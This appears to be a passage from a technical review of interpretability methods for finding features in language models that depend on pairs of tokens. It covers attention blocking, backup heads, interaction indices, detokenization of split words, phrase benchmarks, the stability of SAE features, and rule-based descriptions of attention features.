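Gandikota and colleagues traced how information passes through an intermediate token in Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave the model a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model identified the relevant panel at the word "star", and a group of 16 heads then carried the result to the colon where the answer begins. When the researchers blocked those heads' attention from the colon to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when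 they blocked random heads from the same layers. To find the intermediate token, they replaced the information that the heads read from one token at a time. Replacing it at the shape word changed the answer as predicted in 47.3% of cases, at the question mark in 9.9%, and at any other token in at most 0.2%.

To cover indirect routes, the researcher should also block attention from the tokens in between to the earlier token, first separately and then together with the direct connection. Blocking all of these connections in every layer also checks the code. In a standard transformer, the later position can then no longer depend on the earlier token, so replacing that token should change nothing there.

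If a feature survives when only the direct connection is blocked, the model may still normally use that connection. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually recognise an object by attending from the last token directly to the image. When the researchers blocked that route, the models sent the information through the words of the question and still performed the task. They conclude that blocking attention can reveal what a model could do instead of what it normally does.

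Salazar and colleagues therefore relied mainly on patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. In the example "social and economic security", the researcher would run the same text with "local" in place of "social", then copy the residual stream at "and" and "economic" from that run into the original run, one layer at a time. A drop in the feature's activation shows that those positions normally carry information about "social".

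### Compensation by other heads

Other heads can also make up for a blocked one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-2 Small has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally help copy the name. Removing them changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

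To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with and without the main heads, then rank heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The same comparison works for a feature. After blocking the head that carries "social" to "security", a researcher can look for other heads whose connection to "social" now matters more.

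Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually weakened the main signal and measured 81 other components. Of these, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removed their opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-copying circuit behaved the same way. Under either explanation, blocking one head understates its importance. But if the opposition is already there, partial blocking should produce partial compensation, whereas a backup with a threshold might do nothing at first.

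A connection can also have little visible effect until the researcher blocks a competing one. Khan and colleagues trained versions of Laya with shuffled names, and these models rarely followed a misplaced name. Blocking attention to the descriptions brought the rate back to 56–58%, so the models were still reading the names. Blocking every head in a layer prevents compensation within that layer, and blocking all the layers prevents it in later ones, so the procedure starts with the broadest block and then narrows it.

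### Interaction indices and more than two tokens

The interaction contrast is an old quantity in game theory, which uses it to measure what two players achieve together beyond their separate contributions. Let $v(L)$ be the feature's activation when the tokens in $L$ are original and the other tested tokens are replacements. The Harsanyi interaction of a set $T$, also known as its Möbius coefficient, is

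$$m(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

For two tokens, this equals the interaction contrast. The better-known Shapley value gives each token a single score by dividing every Harsanyi interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes. These scores don't distinguish a conjunction from a sum. In the worked example, "social" and "security" each receive 0.35, just as they would if each word alone produced an activation of 0.35 and the two effects added.

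Interaction indices avoid this by scoring pairs as well as single tokens, but they differ once a third token matters. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 if all three words of a phrase are present and 0 otherwise. For the first two words:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the third word present | 1 |
| Contrast with the third word replaced | 0 |
| Harsanyi interaction of the pair | 0 |
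| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index for pairs | 0.33 |

The Harsanyi interaction assigns the whole effect to the set of three. The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's contrast over the possible states of the third word. The Shapley–Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents as a generalisation of the Shapley value, divides the effect equally among the three pairs. All these values are correct, so anyone reporting a pair interaction has to name the index and state what happened to the rest of the text.

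Exact calculation for $n$ tokens requires $2^n$ inputs. This is manageable for small sets. For example, *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components in the instructions for language model agents. Twenty tokens would require 1,048,576 inputs. Measuring only pairs against one fixed background reduces this to 211 inputs, but misses any dependence on a third token.

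Sampling is a compromise when there are too many combinations to test. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed combinations of 16 active SAE features and measured the effect on the model's output. For each prompt, they sampled 384 of the 65,536 combinations, using 256 to fit a model and 128 to test it. Adding terms for pairs improved the predicted ranking of combinations in all 18 settings, but only raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Pair terms helped more when they added combinations of 16 steering directions, raising the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

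If the researcher doesn't know which tokens interact, a search method can suggest candidates. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions are large and finds them from masked versions of the input, which makes it practical for about 1,000 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits decision trees to the model's responses and reaches similar accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers checked SPEX on questions that combine facts from several documents by using human annotations that only listed relevant words. Such lists can't confirm that two words matter together. The researcher can test a candidate pair directly with the four matched inputs, measuring the feature's activation instead of the model's answer.

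## Phrases and words split into several tokens

Most stored pair features that researchers have described combine adjacent tokens, either two words of a phrase or two pieces of one word. A model has to combine them because each may reveal little about the whole. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these means "north" or "east", as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Phrases raise the same problem, since neither "social" nor "security" alone refers to a pension.

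Features for phrases and split words usually fire on the last token, because a model that processes text from left to right can't store the combined meaning any earlier. At "Space", for example, the next word could still be "Needle", "Station" or "Jam".

Researchers call this joining process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

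### Phrases spread over several neurons

The early layers of many models contain neurons that respond to particular tokens or short sequences. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports them throughout the OPT family, in models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. But a neuron that seems to detect one phrase often detects many others.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 compounds, including "social security" and "prime factors". They compared each phrase with hard negatives, in which one of its words appears without the other. Many single neurons separated a phrase from its hard negatives almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For one neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations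 in ten billion tokens were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Comparisons with hard negatives can't reveal this, because hard negatives always share a word with the target phrase.

A model can still identify a phrase from such neurons by adding several of them together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. These invented activations show how that can work:

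| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "public health" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "high school" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron fires more strongly on some phrase other than "social security", but a threshold of 2.5 on the sum of their activations identifies "social security". Gurnee and colleagues explain that summing works well for phrases because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position. "Prime factors" and "public health" never occur at the same position, so the activations they cause never combine to produce a false positive. A dictionary feature for "social security" could therefore correspond to something the model computes, even if no single neuron computes it.

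### What the last token retains

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) later examined the whole vector at a word's last token instead of single neurons. The study took 10,000 words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last token, but only 61% using the vector at the token before it.

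They also inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word 64% of the time, including the pieces that came before. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of those words, though the prompt could also have failed to extract one.

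As the model builds up the word, information about the separate tokens becomes harder to read. Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from the vector at one position. At the last token of a word or name split into several tokens, the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers for both the current and preceding tokens. They call this effect token erasure, and other tokens didn't show it.

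Erasure could complicate the screening tests. In a middle layer, a feature for "security" might be weak on "social security" because the model has replaced the token's identity with the phrase's. The feature would then have a lower firing rate and look like a token-in-context feature. Comparing it with a similar feature from an earlier layer would help check for this.

However, erasure isn't reliable enough to identify individual phrases. Feucht and colleagues used it to extract about 1,800 token sequences from Llama-2-7B as the model processed 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9% were words or names with several tokens, but the method found less than 2% of all such words in the articles.

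### How attention and the MLP join two pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the MLP. They took 8,933 English words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as single tokens and fed them to the model in pieces. They measured success by comparing the vector at the last piece, near the end of the model, with the vector for the intact word. The split "po" + "or" reached a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

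They then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece. They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap to the successful word this closed:

| Piece that differs | Example | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | 53% | 28% |
| Later | "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% |

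The 28% is from the model's third layer, and the other figures are from its second. When the earlier piece differs, attention has to supply the difference, because the last position starts with the same embedding in both runs. When the later piece differs, attention brings in almost the same information in both runs, and the MLP output supplies the difference.

Attention's output thus depends mainly on the earlier piece. The average cosine similarity between outputs was 0.95 for words with the same first piece and 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Attention therefore comes close to just adding information about the earlier token, which the MLP combines with the later one. In these cases, the interaction contrast before an SAE's threshold should come mostly from the MLP, although Busigin and Pinter didn't measure it.

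The attention intervention closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. "Social security" falls between these cases because it consists of whole words but has a meaning of its own. The experiment doesn't show how much the words in such phrases need to be joined.

It is also unclear how sharply the MLP responds to a particular combination. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as looking up a stored word, and for 85% of words they found an MLP output that promoted the whole word. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because the result changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up or down. But that scaling happens after the neurons have responded, so scaling the output of a lookup could also change the result smoothly. Scaling the signal from attention before it reaches the MLP would be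 a better test.

Words split into more pieces take more layers. The information at the last position was enough to close 80% of the gap by the third layer for two-piece words and by the seventh for six-piece words. The pieces between the first and last pass information along. Replacing all of their vectors in five-piece words lowered the similarity at the last piece by up to 21%, 1.6 times the sum of the effects of replacing them one at a time.

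The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to relative distances, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. If a researcher finds no feature for a split word in an early layer of GPT-2, the feature may still appear in a later layer.

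All of these words have a single-token form, which is the standard for judging success. Rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits have no such form, so the results may not carry over to them.

### Testing a feature for a split word

Forced splits are also useful for testing a feature, because the researcher can choose pieces that form real words in every combination. For a feature that seems to represent "poor", four suitable inputs are:

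| | Later piece "or" | Later piece "em" or "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier piece "po" | "poor" | "poem" |
| Earlier piece "err" | "error" | "errand" |

This comparison is less exact than one with whole words because it uses two replacements for "or", so it helps to repeat it with other sets. The researcher also has to check that the model recognises each split. Busigin and Pinter found that the model made nearly the same predictions after "ad" + "vanced" as after "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" had begun a new word. A feature for "advanced" could fail on that split even though it works in ordinary text.

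A feature can also depend on both pieces without representing a particular word. Busigin and Pinter found a direction in the third layer that distinguishes successful splits from failed ones with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time. A feature along this direction would respond to "po" + "or" and to many other recognised words, so testing it on unrelated split words would show that it isn't specific to "poor".

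### A benchmark of 1,500 phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the hard negatives from Gurnee and colleagues on a much larger scale. From a billion tokens of web text, they kept 11,614 two-word phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough negatives. They then chose the 1,500 with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The fraction compares how often the words occur together with how often they would by chance. The scores ranged from 5.26 to 14.30. If the logarithm is natural, even the words with the lowest score occur together about 190 times as often as they would by chance.

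Shabalin and Piotrowski used 3,200 samples for each phrase. Half contained the phrase, a quarter contained the second word without the first before it, and a quarter contained the first word followed by something else. They trained probes on one or eight units (neurons or transcoder features) from each of the first six layers. They also checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best single unit contained the phrase.

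| Model and units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Top text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, routed neurons | 0.87–0.96 | 0.96–1.00 | 20.1% |

The AUC columns give the range of averages across the six layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, yet the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a single unit represents the phrase. A neuron can separate the phrase from the benchmark's negatives while firing more strongly on hundreds of phrases that the benchmark leaves out.

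The 0.988 is in line with the results for eight neurons, while the check on top texts used only one neuron, so some of the contrast may come from comparing a group with a single neuron. The comparison is fairer for Qwen 3 4B, where single neurons had an average AUC of about 0.95, but only 0.6% of them had the phrase in their top text.

The transcoder's results are better evidence of phrase features, but neither measure is sufficient alone. Two words with high mutual information rarely occur apart, so a feature for "Kong" would probably have "Hong Kong" in its top text without depending on "Hong". The AUC helps to rule this out. A feature that follows only the second word can't separate the phrase from the half of the negatives that contain that word, so its AUC is

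$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.5+\tfrac12\cdot 1=0.75$$

The Gemma transcoder's averages of 0.96 to 0.99 are well above this, so most of the selected features respond more strongly to the phrase than to either word alone. These features may still only add the two words' effects, like the "COVID-19" feature with its bias set to zero. That feature would have a perfect AUC because its activation is always highest on the phrase. Reporting the average activation for each group of samples would distinguish such a feature from one that fires only on the phrase.

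The proportion of top texts that contain the phrase also depends on how the transcoder was trained. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained with a Matryoshka objective, which trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on its own. An ordinary TopK transcoder had a similar AUC, but only 2.6% of its chosen features had the phrase in their top text.

Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. Together, these experts have 90,112 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The larger number may allow more neurons to each specialise in a single phrase. Routing could also help, because a neuron can't respond to tokens that the router sends to other experts. The two models differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

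### Does a phrase feature belong to the model or to the dictionary?

If a feature reflects something in the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random starting point, but many features don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B also appeared in a second SAE. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

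Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features that closely match a single neuron are much more likely than others to reappear when the transcoder is trained with a different seed. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron. In TopK transcoders with 262,144 features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 89% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 3% of the others. Single neurons in that model almost never have a benchmark phrase in the text that activates them most strongly, so most phrase features are probably not neuron features and are less likely to reappear.

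But the phrase benchmark used the first six layers, and the 75.6% comes from a JumpReLU transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders of the same size at layer 22, about 67,000 features reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 recurring features were unlike any single neuron, which is more than a fifth of the dictionary's features that weren't neuron features.

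The matching rule may also underestimate how often TopK features recur. Features unlike any neuron often stayed close to their random starting direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Suppose that two runs learn exactly the same new direction for a phrase, but each encoder keeps a similarity of $c$ to its own unrelated starting direction. The similarity between the two encoders is then

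$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=1-c^2$$

For $c=0.48$ this is 0.77, which is above the threshold of 0.7, but for $c=0.6$ it is 0.64, which is below it. So two features could fire on the same phrase for the same reason and still count as different. Comparing their activations on the same text would avoid this problem.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides evidence that phrase features can be stable. It compares 96 SAEs trained with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The word "phrase" occurred in 32.0% of the machine-written descriptions of stable features and 4.1% of those for unstable features. "Substring" showed the opposite pattern, at 11.3% and 38.9%. Such descriptions are only rough evidence, but the difference makes it unlikely that phrase features are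 mostly accidents of training.

Even the unstable features in that study lay in regions of activation space that recurred across seeds, so different runs may divide the same information differently. One dictionary might have a single feature for "social security", while another has one feature for the phrase in discussions of benefits and another for it in discussions of identity numbers. Each feature would then partly reflect the dictionary, although the information comes from the model.

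Recurrence doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, either. Training two dictionaries on the same text can push both to give a common phrase its own feature, even if the model only stores the two words separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. At layer 22, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the other features alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the original model represents the phrase features they found.

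A more direct test would measure the MLP itself on the four matched inputs. For a transcoder feature, the researcher can project the MLP's actual output onto the feature's decoder direction and calculate the interaction contrast there, where the transcoder's threshold does not affect it. If this contrast is clearly nonzero and the contrast in the MLP's input along the feature's encoder direction is close to zero, the MLP has combined the two words.

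## Writing an attention feature as rules about earlier and later tokens

The four matched inputs test a pair of tokens that the researcher already suspects. For a feature in an attention layer's output, the researcher can use the model's weights to find candidate pairs. Two numbers calculated from a head's query, key and value matrices describe how a pair of tokens affects the feature.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

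Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on what the heads of a layer produce just before the output matrix $W_O$. At that point, head $h$ has only added up values, weighted by attention, and the SAE reads the results of all the heads side by side. Its encoder vector $u$ has a separate piece $u^h$ for each head. Apart from the bias, a feature's value before the threshold is therefore a sum over heads and positions:

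$$u\cdot z_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;u^h\cdot(W^h_V\,x_j)$$

Each term is how much position $j$ contributes to the feature at position $i$ through one head. Kissane and colleagues call this breakdown direct feature attribution.

They trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 Small and judged about 80% of a small random sample of features interpretable. They also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. In the first four layers, these were mainly for single tokens and bigrams, while those in the middle layers were more abstract. About 90% of the heads seemed to have at least two unrelated roles, which is a reason to study features instead of whole heads.

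Direct feature attribution treats the attention weights as fixed, so it identifies the position that supplied the content but not why the head attended there. For example, Kissane and colleagues describe a feature that predicts "board" and fires on the second "black" in a text such as "blackboard … black". The attribution points to "board", but the feature fires only if the current token also matches the one before "board".

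Some of these features depend on more than two tokens. In sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small has to recognise "John" as the repeated name. Researchers knew that some heads pass on a signal about where the name first appeared, but not what the signal was. When Kissane and colleagues removed the features of layer 5 one at a time, three had a notable effect. All three fired on repeated names, and their top examples suggested that they also depended on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

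To check this without the SAE, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. On a scale where deleting these outputs counts as 0%, the model kept 93% of its preference for "Mary" when the other prompts had different names and extra text but the same order around "and". It kept only 43% when the other prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and". The signal at the second "John" therefore depends on the current token, its earlier occurrence and the word beside that occurrence. An earlier layer could mark the first "John" as coming after "and", and layer 5 would then only need to combine two positions.

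### Deriving the two scores

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, added the missing account of where a head attends. They trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 Small, so $u$ now belongs to a single head. They also described the head's input with features from the residual-stream SAEs, so that $x_j\approx\sum_b f_b(x_j)\,d_b$. Substituting this into the attribution formula gives

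$$u\cdot z_i\approx\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\sum_b f_b(x_j)\,V_b,\qquad V_b=u\cdot(W_V\,d_b)$$

The value score $V_b$ measures how much input feature $b$ raises the output feature once the head attends to it. The same substitution on both sides of the query-key product gives

$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_a\sum_b f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)\,S_{ab},\qquad S_{ab}=(W_Q\,d_a)\cdot(W_K\,d_b)$$

with the division by $\sqrt d$ absorbed into $W_Q$. Here $S_{ab}$ is the attention score of a pair of features, and it measures how strongly a position with feature $a$ attends to a position with feature $b$. Multiplied by the two activations, it is the value of an attention pair feature, which Kamath and colleagues use to split the score on a single prompt.

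Neither $V_b$ nor $S_{ab}$ depends on a particular text. If both are high, a position with feature $a$ will tend to attend to an earlier position with feature $b$ and copy something that activates the output feature. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it as "[b] … [a] → feature". It resembles the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues described, with features in place of the three tokens.

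In the first layer, the input features can't depend on other positions, so the rules are about tokens. An output feature that activates only when each of two positions holds a particular token is a stored pair feature.

### The "If … then" feature

One feature in the first layer fires on "then" in passages such as "If that's his attitude, then". Friedman and colleagues list its highest-scoring pairs, and the last column here multiplies the two scores:

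| Earlier token | Value score | Later token | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If" | 0.139 | "then" | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| "If" | 0.139 | "Then" | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| "If" | 0.139 | "you" | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| "Both" | 0.108 | "én" | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

"If … then" ranks first by a clear margin, which agrees with the feature's top examples. The remaining two pairs on the list combine "Both" with features labelled as positions 69 and 81. The SAEs were trained on sequences of 64 tokens, so these pairs could not have occurred in the training data. High scores show what the head would do with a pair, but not whether the pair occurs in text.

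The scores look small because they describe one unit of each feature. Suppose that every input feature has an activation of 5 when present, that the text has ten tokens, and that all other scores are zero. "If … then" then adds $25\times0.132=3.3$ to the attention score of the two positions. The attention weight on "If" is $e^{3.3}/(e^{3.3}+9)\approx0.75$, and the output feature receives $0.75\times5\times0.139\approx0.52$:

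| Text | Weight on "If" | Output feature before its bias |
|---|---|---|
| "If", then "then" | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "If", then "you" | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| "If", then an unrelated word | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| "then" without "If" | none | 0 |

The interaction contrast for "If" and "then" is $0.52-0.07-0+0=0.45$, and it is present before the SAE applies its threshold. The head itself combines the tokens, because "then" changes how much of "If" the head copies.

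Other features need a longer list of rules. A second feature from the same head responds to passages about cars. Its best pairs combine "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with later words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". None of these later words appears in the published top examples, which include passages about a sports sedan and Tesla's Autopilot. Such a feature responds to many related pairs, so testing only one would miss most of what activates it.

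### How well the rules predict activations

A dictionary of 24,576 input features allows about 604 million pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues reduced them in three steps:

1. Keep the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, keep the 100 query-side features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank these pairs by the product of the two scores, or by how much the output feature's activation changes on sample texts when the pair's attention score changes slightly.

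The rules then predict that the output feature is active if at least one of the chosen pairs is present and both of its scores are positive. The test covered 100 random features from each of the 144 heads. For each feature, it used the 100 texts that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random texts that did not activate it (the paper's appendix gives 150 of each). Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predicted.

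About 100 rules described most features well, although Friedman and colleagues don't set a cutoff for "well". Ranking the rules by their effect on sample texts gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in later layers had lower scores and needed more rules.

The test is too easy to show that these features depend on pairs. A random text rarely ends in "then", so a rule that predicted activity on every "then", with or without an earlier "If", would do almost as well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts seldom resemble the real examples closely enough to expose false predictions. A harder test would use texts with "then" but no "If", and texts with "If" followed by other words, similar to the negative examples Gurnee and colleagues built for phrases.

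Two details of the scoring also favour the rules. A set of rules that never predicts activity receives a precision of 1. A rule can also be satisfied when both features of its pair are on the same token, because a head can attend to its own position. In the first layer, such a match depends on only one token, so anyone using the method to find pair features should count only matches at different positions.

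### Absence rules

Because a token that attracts attention takes it away from the others, a feature can depend on a token being absent. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that fires on "com" at the end of web addresses, but not if the text contains "twitter":

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

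They call "twitter" a distractor and the pattern "[twitter] … [com] ↛ feature" an absence rule. The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so the word suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Under the same assumptions as in the "If … then" example, the output feature receives 0.26 without "twitter" and 0.15 if "twitter" replaces one of the neutral words. The lost attention accounts for almost nine tenths of the drop. With an SAE bias of −0.2, the feature would be active without "twitter" and inactive with it.

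Top examples can't reveal this rule because they include only texts on which the feature fired. A reader would see a list of web addresses and conclude that the feature marks their endings. To find the exception, the reader has to search for addresses on which the feature doesn't fire. In a similar search over a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where the pattern for their "board" feature was present but the feature didn't fire, often because the text contained a stronger case of the same kind for another word.

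In the test with four matched inputs, a distractor in the surrounding sentence can also make a real pair feature's contrast small. The replacement words can be distractors too, so it helps to check their attention scores before choosing them.

Friedman and colleagues give several figures for how common absence rules are, which differ partly because they count different things:

| Where the figure appears | What it counts | Share with a distractor |
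|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Features in the first layer | Over a fourth |
| Introduction | Skip-gram features, apparently in the first layer | Over a third |
| Results | Skip-gram features, with no layer specified | A majority |
| Appendix | All tested features, layer by layer | Rises with depth |

The first two figures are compatible if about three quarters of the first layer's features count as skip-gram features. The rise with depth can explain why the overall figure is a majority. The main text and the appendix also use different methods. The main text starts from the input feature with the highest value score and finds the query-side feature that attends to it most, while the appendix uses the pair with the highest product.

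All of these figures probably overstate how much distractors matter in ordinary text. A feature counts toward them if any input feature in the dictionary has a higher attention score than the chosen one and a value score even slightly below zero. Suppose the chosen feature ranks fifth in attention score and value scores are equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that at least one of the four features above it has a negative value score is then $1-(1/2)^4$, or 94%. A more useful figure is how often the distractor occurs. Depending on the layer, it was present in 5% to 25% of the texts that contained the pair, and activations were lower on average when it was present.

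An experiment by Friedman and colleagues supports the idea that distractors cause activation to fall. For features in the first layer, they put copies of the distractor in front of texts that contained the pair, and the average activation fell as they added more. They don't report a comparison with neutral words, which would also take some attention. In the web address example, one neutral word in front would lower the output feature from 0.26 to 0.25, so part of the measured effect may not be specific to the distractor.

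### Counting rules

A head can also spread its attention over several copies of a word. Suppose that $n$ copies each have a score of $s$, and that the exponentials of all the other scores add up to $c$. The copies' combined weight is then

$$\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s}+c}$$

With $e^s=1$ and $c=4$, this weight is 0.20 for one copy, 0.33 for two, 0.43 for three and 0.50 for four. With an SAE threshold equivalent to a weight of 0.4, the output feature would activate only when there are at least three copies. If a second word lowers the feature's activation, the result can depend on which word occurs more often.

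Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules in GPT-2 Small by inspecting examples. One first-layer feature fires on "games", and its published examples fit the pattern:

| Text | Occurrences of "games" | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to girls who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Bugs in old PC and Nintendo games | 3 | 0.63 |
| Games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
| A team's record in close games | 2 | 0.51 |

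Four examples are too few to establish a counting rule, since the texts differ in other ways. Replacing the earlier occurrences with "movies" one at a time would test the rule directly.

This feature would probably pass the screen for single-token features, because "games" dominates its top activations. A reader of those examples would see the shared word but could easily overlook how often it occurs. The feature's activation depends on every occurrence of the word so far, not just the current token, so it is neither token-level nor clearly a pair feature.

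### Assumptions that can fail

The rules treat each token as if it had a single relevant feature, but the attention score adds up every combination of active features at the two positions. With 20 active features at each, there are 400 terms, and some may cancel the one the rule describes. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a head where "If" and "then" match well but their positions match badly when far apart. If the words add 3.3 to the score and the positions subtract 3, only 0.3 remains, yet the rule would still predict that the feature is active. Repeating the four matched inputs at several distances would expose the error.

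The method also assumes that the feature that attracts attention is the one that supplies the content. This isn't true of a head that always attends to the preceding token, because position determines where it attends and the word there determines what it copies. Friedman and colleagues mention a feature for "the previous token is an adjective" as a possible case. Induction heads, as in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, also use one feature to attract attention and another to supply the content.

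This second assumption matters for phrases. If a previous-token head carries "social" to "security", the two words may have a low attention score because the head would attend to any word in that position, so the ranking could miss the connection. The rules therefore suit pairs that can occur at varying distances, such as "If … then", better than fixed phrases. Blocking attention is the safer way to find the connection in a phrase.

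In later layers, the input features may depend on several tokens, so each rule has to refer to other rules. In a model with only attention layers, this can produce patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c]". MLP layers don't fit this form, and ignoring them leaves the description incomplete. The lower scores in later layers could therefore reflect the model's more complex behaviour or a poor choice of input features. Friedman and colleagues suggest training the input and output dictionaries together and favouring shorter rules.

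Kissane and colleagues combined all the heads of a layer because several heads may produce one feature together. With a separate SAE for each head, such a feature could appear as several weaker ones, each with an incomplete set of rules.

### Summaries of heads and programs

Later work also tries to describe attention without listing millions of pairs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the query-key match between every two features in a dictionary and applies softmax across all possible keys. It then looks for features that attend mostly to a few keys and features that receive strong attention from several queries. This gives a quick overview of a head, but the simulated weights are computed as if every feature in the dictionary were active at once. In a real text, a key competes only with the features active there, so its weight can be very different.

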